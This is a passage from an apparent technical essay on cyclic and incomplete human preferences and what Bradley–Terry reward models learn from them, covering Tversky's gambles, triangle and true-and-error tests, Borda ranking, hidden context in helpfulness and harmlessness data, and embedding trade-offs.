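This condition is called the triangle inequality because it can be rearranged into the rule that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. The three rates for Condorcet's voters are each two thirds, so they sum to exactly 2 and satisfy the condition. Three rates of 0.70 sum to 2.1 and violate it, so no mixture of transitive orders could have produced them. With up to five options, if every set of three satisfies the condition, some mixture of transitive orders fits all the choice probabilities.

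The triangle test is sometimes stricter than weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues give the student's friend an adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 70%. These rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but around the cycle they sum to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, above the triangle test's limit of 2. A can rank below C only when A ranks below B or B ranks below C. Each happens 10% of the time, so A can rank below C at most 20% of the time, but this adviser chooses C over A 30% of the time.

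Simply counting cycles, as many researchers have done, can be misleading. Suppose someone chooses between every pair of 102 options, and all their choices follow one ranking except for a single pair, which they reverse. The reversal creates one cycle of three options if the two options are two places apart in the ranking, but 100 such cycles if they are the best and the worst.

### Tversky's gambles

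Tversky designed his gambles around a decision rule that would produce cycles. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance by 1/24, up to gamble e, which offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc. Tversky expected some students to ignore small differences in chance and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large.

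A student who ignores differences of up to two twenty-fourths in the chance of winning would choose a over c and c over e for the larger prize, but e over a for the better chance. This rule predicts what the student discussed earlier, whose choices among a, c and e formed a cycle, chose most often in each of the ten pairs. Another student described a similar rule in an interview afterwards. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

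Tversky concluded that five of his eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain. As Regenwetter and colleagues recount, Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that he had compared his test statistic with the wrong distribution. With the correct distribution, only one violation was significant. Over the following decades, hundreds of papers cited Tversky, but fewer than 25 cited the correction.

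Regenwetter and colleagues then applied the triangle test. For the student with the cycle among a, c and e, the rates sum to 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.15, which exceeds the limit. But each rate comes from only 20 choices, and a chooser who followed a mixture of transitive orders would show deviations at least this large about a third of the time. Six of the eight students exceeded the limit on at least one triple, but only one did so significantly. That student chose a over d in 60% of trials, d over e in 100% and e over a in 75%, a sum of 2.35. Since Tversky had selected these students for signs of intransitivity, one significant result is weak evidence of intransitive preferences.

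They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles at current prices, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. That gave 54 sets of choices, each with 20 choices per pair. The choices passed the triangle test outright in 23 sets and failed it significantly in only two, which is no more than chance would produce. However, both failures came from the same student. False alarms should fall on students at random, so this student's preferences may really have been intransitive.

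The researchers also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled choices from many people, as data for reward models do. Twelve were outside the limits, four of them significantly. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to describe a population as a mixture of rankings, but it doesn't show that the individuals were transitive, since opposite cycles cancel out when people's choices are pooled.

### Separating errors from preferences

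The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objects that the triangle test can be wrong in both directions. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of a person who always ranks A above B above C but errs in 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. This person's choice rates are the same as the second adviser's above. The rates fail the test even though the ranking never changes, because the test assumes that each choice follows the person's ranking at that moment without error.

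In Birnbaum's opposite example, a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, has the reverse cycle another third of the time, and ranks A above B above C the remaining third. The person therefore prefers A to B two thirds of the time, B to C two thirds of the time, and C to A one third of the time. These rates pass both the triangle test and weak stochastic transitivity, even though the person's preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

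In Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, each person answers the same question twice in a short session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that preferences do not change within a session, so if the two answers differ, one of them is an error. If a person makes an error with probability e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a person whose answers differ 18% of the time has an error rate of 10%.

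Once the error rates are known, a repeated cycle is evidence about whether the person's preferences are cyclic. Someone with a fixed ranking and a 10% error rate on each pair will produce a cycle in about 9% of passes through the three pairs, but will produce the same cycle twice in one session less than 1% of the time. The model estimates how often the person holds each of the eight possible patterns of preference over three pairs, and transitivity is the hypothesis that the two cyclic patterns have probability zero.

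The gambles come from *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (Pogrebna and Butler, 2018). Each has three equally likely prizes. In one triple, X pays 15, 15 or 3 pounds, Y always pays 10, and Z pays 27, 5 or 5. If the gambles are played separately, X beats Y and Y beats Z with probability two thirds each, and Z beats X with probability five ninths. Anyone who picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. One hundred people answered questions about 11 such triples twice. Some of their choices formed this kind of cycle, but more formed the reverse. For the four triples with the most cycles, an estimated 11% of preference patterns under the true-and-error model were the expected cycle and 33% were its reverse.

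Birnbaum then gave those four triples to 24 students in 30 sessions each, so that every student answered each question 60 times. He excluded two students who answered almost at random. Seven of the other 22 showed statistically significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Cycles made up 14% of the estimated preference patterns overall. One student seems to have almost always picked the more probable winner.

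Another student started with mostly transitive choices and changed after about 20 sessions. In the last eight sessions, the student chose in the same cycle for all four triples, both times, for 64 cycles in a row. Yet the student's average rates over the whole experiment passed the triangle test for every triple, so an analyst who saw only those averages would have called the student transitive. For the first triple, the rates were 0.45, 1.00 and 0.33, which sum to 1.78.

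The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption in Regenwetter and colleagues' significance tests that each choice is an independent draw from the mixture. For 21 of the 22 students, answers agreed more when the sessions were closer together, as they would if preferences drifted slowly. The true-and-error model fitted three students poorly, including the one with 64 cycles, though that student's cyclic pattern is clear without a model. The rate of cycles also seems to vary with the setting. In a larger and shorter experiment with the same four triples, the estimated rate for 220 students was only about 3%.

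### Extreme cases and response times

Some people's choices are so cyclic that the dispute over statistics hardly matters. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (2010) describes an experiment in which 27 people lay in a brain scanner and chose between gambles like Tversky's, again with 20 choices per pair. One participant chose A over B every time, B over C in 80% of trials, and C over A in 95%. These proportions sum to 1.00 + 0.80 + 0.95 = 2.75.

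Errors could not easily explain this cycle, because under any fixed ranking of the three gambles, this person would have to make errors in at least 80% of the choices for some pair. Allowing the ranking to change as well still doesn't explain it. If a person's ranking varies and they also make errors in at most half of the choices for any pair, the long-run choice rates around a cycle can sum to at most 2.5.

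The researchers classified 17 of the 27 people as intransitive, using a threshold that fewer than 5% of simulated choosers crossed when they chose rationally but with errors. All 27 people chose the better gamble when two gambles differed only in the prize or only in the chance of winning, so they could see the differences and were paying attention. When both the prize and the chance differed, the intransitive group behaved as Tversky predicted, taking the larger prize when the gambles were similar and the better chance when they were very different. The classification is less conclusive than the extreme case because it does not rule out that people's preferences changed.

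*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to help distinguish cycles in preferences from cycles caused by error. People take longer and make more errors when choosing between options they value almost equally. A cycle that results from error should therefore usually contain at least one slow choice. The paper examines the scanner experiment and a second data set, counting a choice as fast if its average time was below that person's median. Only fast choices were involved in 90% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the scanner data and 54% in the second data set.

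Their stricter formal test counts A as preferred to B only if, for every time limit, the person chose A within the limit at least as often as B. The first adviser's preferences change from day to day. She chooses the library over the alumni centre on only one day in three, but on that day the library is the closest of the three places and the alumni centre the furthest, so the choice is easy. On the other two days she chooses the alumni centre by a smaller margin. If easy choices are quick, she chooses the library more often within short time limits but the alumni centre more often overall. The test therefore finds no preference between them, and no cycle.

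Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that many cycles survived this test in both data sets, and they consider the debate settled. They assume that response times reflect only strength of preference, which would be false for someone who answers some questions quickly out of habit. Still, their result, the 64 repeated cycles and the sum of 2.75 together make a good case that some people have cyclic preferences. It is much less clear how common such preferences are outside the laboratory, because researchers mostly used gambles designed to bring them out. A rate measured on these gambles is weak evidence of how common cycles are when people compare, for example, answers from a chatbot.

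### What pairs leave out

Birnbaum's method requires the same people to answer the same questions repeatedly. Data for reward models usually consist of single judgements by many people, and pooling these loses a lot of information. The following three populations differ completely, but in each one people split 50/50 on every pair of options.

| Population | Share who would pick A, B and C as the best of three |
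|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A | 50%, 0%, 50% |
| All six rankings are equally common | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Half prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and half the reverse | Their preferences do not determine a best option |

In the first population, an observer who knows that someone likes A can infer that they dislike C. Such correlations are useful for personalising a service, but they cannot be recovered from pairwise choice probabilities. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove this for the correlated probit model, a random utility model in which the utilities of the options follow a joint normal distribution across people. For three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations give exactly the same choice probabilities for every pair, so collecting more pairwise choices cannot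 distinguish between them.

With three options, the model has four free numbers once the arbitrary zero point and scale of utility are fixed, two for the averages and two for the spread and correlations. The three pairs give only three probabilities, which are too few to determine them. Rankings of three options give five independent probabilities, because there are six possible rankings and their probabilities add up to one. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these five determine the model uniquely, and that rankings of three are also enough when there are more than three options.

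Developers could find the probability of each ranking without asking people to rank all three options, by combining ordinary comparisons with questions that ask only for the best of three. A person chooses B over C either when B is their favorite of the three or when their ranking is A, B, C. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is therefore the probability of choosing B over C minus the probability of picking B as the best of three.

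The number of rankings needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and the researchers prove that no method can improve much on this growth rate. But their guarantee is far from practical because it includes the factor 1/γ²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on how common each ranking of any three options is. Even in the best case, with all six rankings equally common, this factor is more than 10¹⁸. In their experiments, they fitted the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the averages and correlations that make the recorded choices most probable.

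One test of the fitted model used a person's ranking of four options to predict which of two others the person would prefer. In simulated data where the options were equally popular on average but strongly correlated, a model trained on choices from three options was right 79% of the time. A standard logit model, which ignores correlations, was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The advantage nearly disappeared with real data. In one set of sushi rankings, the fitted model was right 68% of the time and the logit model 66%, and in most of the film data the two were about equally accurate. Some films and dishes are more popular than others, and a model can predict many choices from that alone.

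Correlations mattered more when the task was to choose a menu. To serve people best with two kinds of sushi, the logit model selected fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are both popular. The model trained on choices from three options replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin. Many people dislike sea urchin, but it appeals to those who care less for tuna, so more people found their favourite on the menu.

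Rankings of three options can't reveal cyclic preferences. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A still has to put one option first, and any ranking is transitive by definition. To find such people, developers would have to give the same annotator all three pairs, repeat them within a session, and record who gave each answer. Regenwetter and colleagues also recommend letting people say that they are indifferent. In a forced choice, someone with no preference among the three options may pick at random, and a quarter of the resulting patterns will be cycles.

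## What a score model learns from cyclic choices

A score model ranks the options even when the choices form a cycle, so it has to get at least one of the majorities wrong. Which ones it gets wrong depends on how strong the majorities are and on how often people compared each pair, though how often they compared a pair isn't evidence of what they prefer.

### When scores fit

The Bradley–Terry model requires odds to multiply along a chain of choices. This is easiest to check in log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds, because these add instead. They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Under the model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in scores, s(A) − s(B). Adding these differences around a loop of three comparisons gives

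(s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0,

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If scores reproduce the choice probabilities, the log-odds around every loop of compared pairs must therefore sum to zero.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that the reverse also holds, provided no choice is unanimous and chains of comparisons connect all the options. The scores can be found by setting one option's score to zero and adding up the log-odds along any chain from it to another option. If every loop sums to zero, every chain to the same option gives the same score.

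A majority cycle always fails this test, since all its log-odds are positive. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, the log-odds sum to 3 × log 2, or about 2.08. But choices without a majority cycle can fail almost as badly. For a, b and c, the three gambles that Tversky's student ordered consistently, the sum is about 1.99.

The number of independent loops that have to sum to zero is the number of pairs minus the number of free scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n − 1 free scores for n options, which makes six loops for five options and 4,851 for a hundred. Real choices will hardly ever make every loop sum to exactly zero, so the practical questions are how far the sums are from zero and how the model handles the difference.

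A developer can also make the condition hold by drawing each prompt's preferred answer from a strong language model and, independently, its rejected answer from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that scores then fit exactly. Each answer's score is the logarithm of its frequency among the preferred answers divided by its frequency among the rejected ones. A good fit to such data is therefore not evidence that anyone's preferences are orderly. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer makes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two answers are then not independent.

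### The closest score model

When no scores fit, training finds the score model whose predictions are closest to the choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove this by splitting the expected loss into two parts. One part is the loss that would remain even if the model knew every choice probability, and no scores can change it. The other is an average over pairs of

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

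where p is the probability that people choose the first option and q is the model's prediction. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. Each pair's weight in the average is its share of all comparisons, so a pair that makes up 10% of the data counts ten times as much as one that makes up 1%.

Each recorded choice pushes two scores apart or together, and training settles on the best scores, where the pushes on each option cancel. At these scores, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins. The predictions can still be wrong for every pair, as long as each option's errors add up to zero.

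A developer could therefore add a cycle to the data without changing the scores. Suppose they reverse ten records in which people chose B over A, ten of C over B, and ten of A over C. Each option gains ten wins against one rival and loses ten against the other, so the win totals and the scores stay the same.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 16 artificial items whose true scores they knew. They trained small networks on choices that fit those scores and on choices with up to 20 such cycles added per context. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the learned scores was 0.098 without the cycles and 0.073 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The scores alone would therefore not have revealed the cycles. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points without the cycles and 6.6 points with them. More data brought the scores closer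 to the same target in both cases but could not remove the extra error in the probabilities.

### A balanced cycle

The balance condition lets us work out by hand what a score model learns from a small set of choices. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time, and compare all three pairs equally often. Each option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall. Equal scores also predict that each option wins half its comparisons, so they meet the condition, and no unequal scores do. The model therefore gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

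The score model would learn the same scores if people chose at random, or if the majorities in the cycle were 99% instead of 67%. A population with strong cyclic preferences therefore looks indifferent. With 67% majorities, the model's average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that used the true probabilities. A developer who sees a loss of 0.693 can't tell whether the choices were random or cyclic without checking the choice rates for each pair. In a real sample, the three options' win rates would also differ slightly by chance, and the model would rank the options by those differences.

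### A rarely compared pair

Now suppose that people make the same choices but seldom compare C with A. The table shows the predictions that satisfy the balance condition.

| Comparisons of C with A, per 100 of each other pair | Predicted: A over B, and B over C | Predicted: A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 54% | 58% |
| 10 | 63% | 74% |
| 1 | 66% | 79% |
| People's actual choices | 67% | 33% |

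As comparisons of C with A become rarer, the model fits the other two pairs more closely, and its log-odds for A over B and for B over C each approach log 2. The log-odds of A over C are the sum of these, so they approach 2 × log 2, or odds of 4 to 1. The model therefore gives A close to an 80% probability of being chosen over C, although people choose A only one time in three.

The error for C and A is hard to detect from the average loss. In the table's last row of predictions, the divergence for this pair is about 0.49, but the pair makes up only one comparison in 201, so it adds about 0.002 to the loss.

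The data collector could put any of the three options first in this way without changing the choice rates. If people rarely compared A with B, the model would rank B first, then C, then A. If they rarely compared B with C, it would rank C first.

Large data sets are often this uneven. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The 32 models in the main analysis form 496 possible pairs, but only 74 pairs had at least 100 votes that were not ties. The problem is more extreme for reward models. People never compare most pairs of possible answers, so the model's predictions for those pairs depend on how it generalises.

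### A favourite that comes second

A score model can also contradict a majority when there is no cycle. Suppose 100 people each judge all three pairs of A, B and C.

| Ranking | Number of people |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 59 |
| B, C, A | 40 |
| A, C, B | 1 |

People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 99% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity with A ranked first, and A is the favourite of 60 people out of 100. Yet the model ranks B first, with a score of about 1.51 to A's score of about 1.22 when C's score is set to zero.

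The model predicts that most people choose B over A, although 60% choose A, because people almost always choose B over C. Fitting that near-unanimous choice requires a large gap between the scores of B and C. Lowering C's score widens the gap but makes the model overstate how often people choose A over C. Raising B's score also widens it but makes the prediction for A and B wrong. The best fit does some of both and predicts 82% for B over C, 77% for A over C, and 57% for B over A.

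In general, if people compare all pairs equally often, a score model ranks the options by their average win rates. Here A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 69.5% and C 20.5%, so the model ranks B first, then A, then C. The rule holds because an option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, and therefore a higher predicted win rate. The balance condition makes predicted and actual win rates equal, so the scores have the same order as the actual win rates. Voting theorists call this the Borda order, because it matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their positions on each ballot.

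The rule may fail if people compare some pairs more often than others, as *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes alongside its own proof. In the example, A would come first if people compared B with C less than about 34% as often as each of the other pairs. The rule also assumes that the model can give any option any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that models whose scores are a linear function of an option's features can contradict consistent majorities even when people compare all pairs equally often.

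Ranking B first may be reasonable, because B is a better compromise. Forty people put A last and only one puts B last. But the order of A and B depends on C, which hardly anyone prefers to B. Without C, the data would show only that 60% choose A over B, and the model would rank A first. The result also matters more for a language model than for a published ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that a fully optimised language model will always give the answer with the highest score, even if another answer would beat every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. In the example, it would always answer B, although 60% of people prefer A.

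Such reversals can also occur when annotators agree on the values. In an example from Xing, annotators all value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, but notice some differences more easily than others. The log-odds of a choice are the difference in value multiplied by the annotators' attention to it. If attention is 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2 for B and C, people choose A over each of the others 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but the model ranks B first because its average win rate is 64%, compared with 60% for A. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard because the options are close in value from pairs that are hard because the difference is easy to miss, but a score model treats the options as close in value in both cases.

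### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the Borda result into the study of reward models, although they credit a similar result to earlier work on ranking. They study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not part of the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions the annotator was following. The model has to give each option one score whatever the context was, so it has to combine the contexts. They prove that it does so by Borda count when data is unlimited and pairs are drawn uniformly at random.

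They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises high-school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices would give this information a low score, although it matters a great deal to the students who need it.

More data would not help, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant and the other 20% each gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2. If the 20% gained only 3 each, the average would be a loss of 0.2. In both cases, 80% of users choose the answer without the information, so the comparisons are identical and no method could use them to determine whether the information helps on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general. They also show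 that the learned order can differ from the order by average value even if the majority prefers the option with the higher average value in every pair.

However, the learned order matches the average values, under mild conditions, if hidden context shifts each option's value independently and with the same distribution. This requirement is close to the usual assumption of a ranking plus random error. It fails in the Pell Grant case because users' incomes change one answer's value far more than the other's.

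Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. In the earlier example, the 59 people who rank A, B, C want A to win. If 20 of them pretended to prefer C to B, the share choosing B over C would fall from 99% to 79%. B's average win rate would then be 59.5%, just below A's 60%, and the model would rank A first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context in real data using comparisons from Anthropic. Annotators had labelled half of them by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then had each model score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher.

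| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves had no information about which question an annotator had been answering, and a very helpful answer could earn a high score even though it was harmful. The researchers therefore trained a different kind of model, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. Answers on which the two sets of instructions conflict should get a wide range. When they ranked answers by the bottom of the range, one version of this model ranked the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness.

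These results show that mixing two instructions affects which answers a reward model scores higher. They don't test the Borda theorem itself, because the theorem assumes that people compare all the options with each other, and each conversation in the data has only two answers.

### How far real choices depart from scores

Xing's study of Chatbot Arena analyzed 15,001 votes, not counting ties, on the 74 pairs. Xing used Hodge decomposition to split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log-odds and weighted by the number of votes. Random variation in the votes would produce some cyclic remainder even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, but in simulations of that case the remainder averaged only 2.5% and reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

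The votes fit the model closely but not exactly. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed choice rates, or about 0.0013 bits after a correction for random variation. For a balanced cycle with majorities of two thirds, the best scores would lose 0.082 bits, about 60 times the corrected loss.

The small figure is only partly reassuring for developers of reward models, because a reward model scores individual answers to one prompt, while this study compares whole language models using choice rates averaged over many prompts and voters. Averaging can cancel out opposite cycles on different prompts, and it can also create cycles that no single voter has. The cyclic part could therefore be larger or smaller for individual answers. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where answers may take more effort to judge. This would be expected under Xing's theory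 of limited attention, though Xing acknowledges that the data do not establish attention as the cause.

### Embeddings and the cost of agreement

The examples so far assume that a model can give every option its own score. In a reward model, a language model first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small final layer then turns the embedding into a score, so two answers with the same embedding get the same score. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) ask how the choice of embedding affects what a reward model can learn from people who disagree.

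They measure a model by its excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts choices than a model that knew every choice probability. They prove that this splits exactly into two parts:

- Embedding loss is what the model loses because the embedding treats different answers as the same. It is the divergence between the true choice probabilities and their averages over pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart.
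- Agreement cost is the divergence between those averages and the model's predictions. Some of it is unavoidable if no scores fit the averages.

The balanced cycle illustrates the split. In Dong and colleagues' version, two yes-or-no features describe each answer. A has only the first feature, B has only the second, and C has both. An embedding that records just the first feature cannot distinguish A from C, so it treats them as one option. People choose A over B two thirds of the time and C over B one third of the time, so on average they choose the combined option over B half the time. Equal scores fit that average exactly, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is 0.057 for each comparison of two different answers.

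An embedding that records both features distinguishes all three answers, so its embedding loss is zero. But the cycle now remains in the embedded data, and no scores can fit it, so the agreement cost is 0.057. The best model predicts 50% for every pair in both cases, so the total is the same and only the explanation for the errors differs.

Dong and colleagues argue that, in general, a richer embedding reduces the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by revealing disagreements that a poorer one would average away. They prove lower bounds on both, assuming that each richer embedding keeps all the distinctions of the poorer ones and that the scores are not too extreme. The bound on agreement cost grows with the squares of the loop sums described earlier. As the embedding becomes richer, the lower bound on embedding loss falls while a lower bound on agreement cost rises. They conclude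 that the best embedding may be neither the poorest nor the richest.

However, a richer embedding cannot raise the lowest achievable excess loss if it keeps every distinction that a poorer one makes, because the final layer can ignore the new distinctions and give the same scores as before. It can move loss from one part to the other, as in the balanced cycle, but it can make the total worse only if something else goes wrong, for example if training does not find the best scores or there is too little data to estimate them.

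Dong and colleagues used three collections of human judgements: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of kinds of sushi) and MT-Bench (choices between chatbots' answers in conversations). They turned the ratings and rankings into choices between pairs, and used pretrained language models to embed the jokes, the sushi and the answers. As they increased the number of dimensions in the embedding, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose on all three data sets. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

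The fall and rise of the two parts support the theory. If the larger embeddings kept all the distinctions of the smaller ones, the lowest point in between must have another cause. The researchers fitted one score to each group of items with the same embedding. They used gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may have stopped before reaching the best scores.

They also examined direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model still assigns each answer an implicit score, based on how much more probable the answer has become since the start of training, so it cannot represent a cycle either. Here, they averaged the implicit scores from a fixed language model within each group without refitting them to the data, so the total could rise as the groups became finer.

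Agreement cost also does not measure how many cycles the data contain. In Jester and Sushi, each person's choices come from ratings or a ranking and cannot be cyclic, so any misfit comes from pooling people who disagree. Such misfit can arise even without a majority cycle. With an embedding that distinguishes A, B and C, the 100 people whose favourite came second produce an agreement cost of about 0.097, well above the 0.057 of the balanced cycle. A low agreement cost does not mean that people agree, because an embedding that treated all answers as identical would have an agreement cost of zero.

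Developers usually train the embedding and the final layer together, but this may not find a good balance automatically. Dong and colleagues studied a simplified process that alternates between fitting the reward model and shifting the mix of answers towards those with high scores. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next. The process can stop changing only when all the remaining answers have the same score, so that the reward model no longer ranks them. In a simulation of ten rounds on artificial data, the total excess loss rose.

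## What a model learns when the chooser cannot compare the options

Someone who cannot compare two options may have no cyclic preferences, but a score model trained on her forced choices can rank one option above the other.

### The small-improvement argument

The woman with two job offers has no favourite between the better-paid job (A) and the one in her parents' town (B). She prefers A with a slightly higher salary (A+) to A, but still has no favourite between A+ and B. If her preferences are transitive, A and B therefore cannot be equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

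The argument has a gap, because people may treat two options as equal when they differ only a little. Suppose she values job A+ at 0.6, B at 0 and A at −0.6, and has no preference between jobs whose values differ by less than 1. She would then prefer A+ to A but have no preference between B and either of them, even though each job has a single value for her.

A second raise closes this gap. If she prefers the twice-improved job to A+, and A+ to A, the values of the twice-improved job and A must differ by at least 2, so B's value cannot be less than 1 away from both. If she still has no favourite between B and any of the other three jobs, no values with this tolerance can explain her answers.

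Even two raises can't show whether she is able to compare the jobs if her tolerance varies from pair to pair. Salaries are easy to compare with each other but hard to compare with living near one's parents, so she may have a complete ranking but apply it very unreliably to unlike jobs. She might choose A+ over B 52% of the time, while someone who could not compare them would choose it 50% of the time. An experimenter would need about 2,400 repetitions to estimate her rate to within two percentage points, so in practice choice rates alone can hardly distinguish the two cases.

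### What forced choice hides

*Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) explains why economists found it convenient to assume that preferences are complete. If a person's preferences are complete, choosing A over B shows that she considers A at least as good as B. If they are incomplete, the choice may show only that she had to choose something.

Suppose that people choose at random when they have no favourite. If they must choose between A and B, they will pick each half the time, whether the two are equally good or incomparable. Only comparisons with A+, a slightly improved version of A, can distinguish these cases. People will choose A+ over B if A and B are equally good, but may still choose at random if A and B are incomparable.

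| How A and B compare | A+ over A | A over B | A+ over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Incomparable | 95% | 50% | 50% |

Bradley–Terry scores fit the first row exactly, with the same score for A and B and a score 2.94 higher for A+. No scores fit the second row exactly, because the log-odds around the loop sum to 2.94 instead of zero. If the data contain equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, training converges to the scores at which each job's predicted wins equal its actual wins, which are 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A. The model predicts 79% for A+ over A, 66% for A+ over B, and 66% for B over A. It ranks the jobs A+, B, A, although the woman never favoured B over A or A+ over B.

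The model fits these choices less well than it fits the balanced cycle with two-thirds majorities. The average divergence between the choices and the predictions is 0.070 per comparison, compared with 0.057 for the cycle.

The ranking of A and B also depends on which third job the data include. Suppose the data collector replaces A+ with a version of A with a slightly lower salary, and the woman chooses A over it 95% of the time. The same calculation now ranks A above B and predicts that she will choose A over B 66% of the time. The ranking is reversed even though she chooses each of A and B half the time in both data sets.

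If an assistant used the original scores to pick a job for her, it would pick A+ from all three, and she would have no complaint, since she prefers neither of the others to A+. If only A and B were available, it would pick B every time, whereas a better assistant would ask her.

A pair model can reproduce all three choice rates, which together rule out equal value but do not establish that anyone finds the jobs incomparable. The same pooled rates would arise if half of a population ranked the jobs A+, A, B, the other half ranked them B, A+, A, and everyone erred in 5% of choices between A+ and A. The sum around the loop is 0.95 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.95, so the rates pass the triangle test for mixtures of transitive orders. A developer with one answer from each annotator could not tell whether the annotators were undecided or split between these two rankings.

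### Ways to reveal incomparability

Forced choices between pairs do not reveal whether someone is indifferent or indecisive. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that choice behaviour can distinguish the two if one relaxes the weak axiom of revealed preference. This axiom implies that if someone would accept B but not A from a menu containing both, she would not accept A from any menu that includes B. The job-seeker has a good reason to violate it. She would accept either A or B when they are the only options, but once A+ is added, she would accept B and no longer accept A. If A and B were equally good to her, she would accept only A+.

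An observer can use this difference only if they know every option the person would accept, and an ordinary choice shows only one. In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, Gerasimou (2021) therefore ran an experiment in which 282 people could pick several gift-card bundles from each menu. One treatment forced them to choose, and another let them choose nothing.

#### Paying to postpone

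Other researchers let participants avoid the choice if they gave something up. Danan and Ziegelmeyer's *Are preferences complete?* (2006) came closest to the small-improvement argument. Participants could commit at once to an improved lottery or an improved sum of money, or wait a week and choose between the original versions. Someone who already prefers the lottery, or considers the two equally good, should take the improved lottery now. Some participants waited anyway, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

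*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) tested whether forcing people to choose makes them less consistent. The researchers showed students every menu of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose each time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one menu for each participant, who then had to make a final choice from it. One participant in four won the chosen headset. A winner who had deferred at that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while changing an earlier choice cost several pounds. Someone indifferent between the headsets has no reason to pay to defer, since she could just pick one.

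In the group that could defer, 35% did so at least once, and these people deferred at nearly half of their menus. Among everyone in the group that could defer, 71% made choices with no reversals or cycles, compared with 57% of the group that had to choose. But people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When the researchers corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus, the gap fell from 14 percentage points to about 4.

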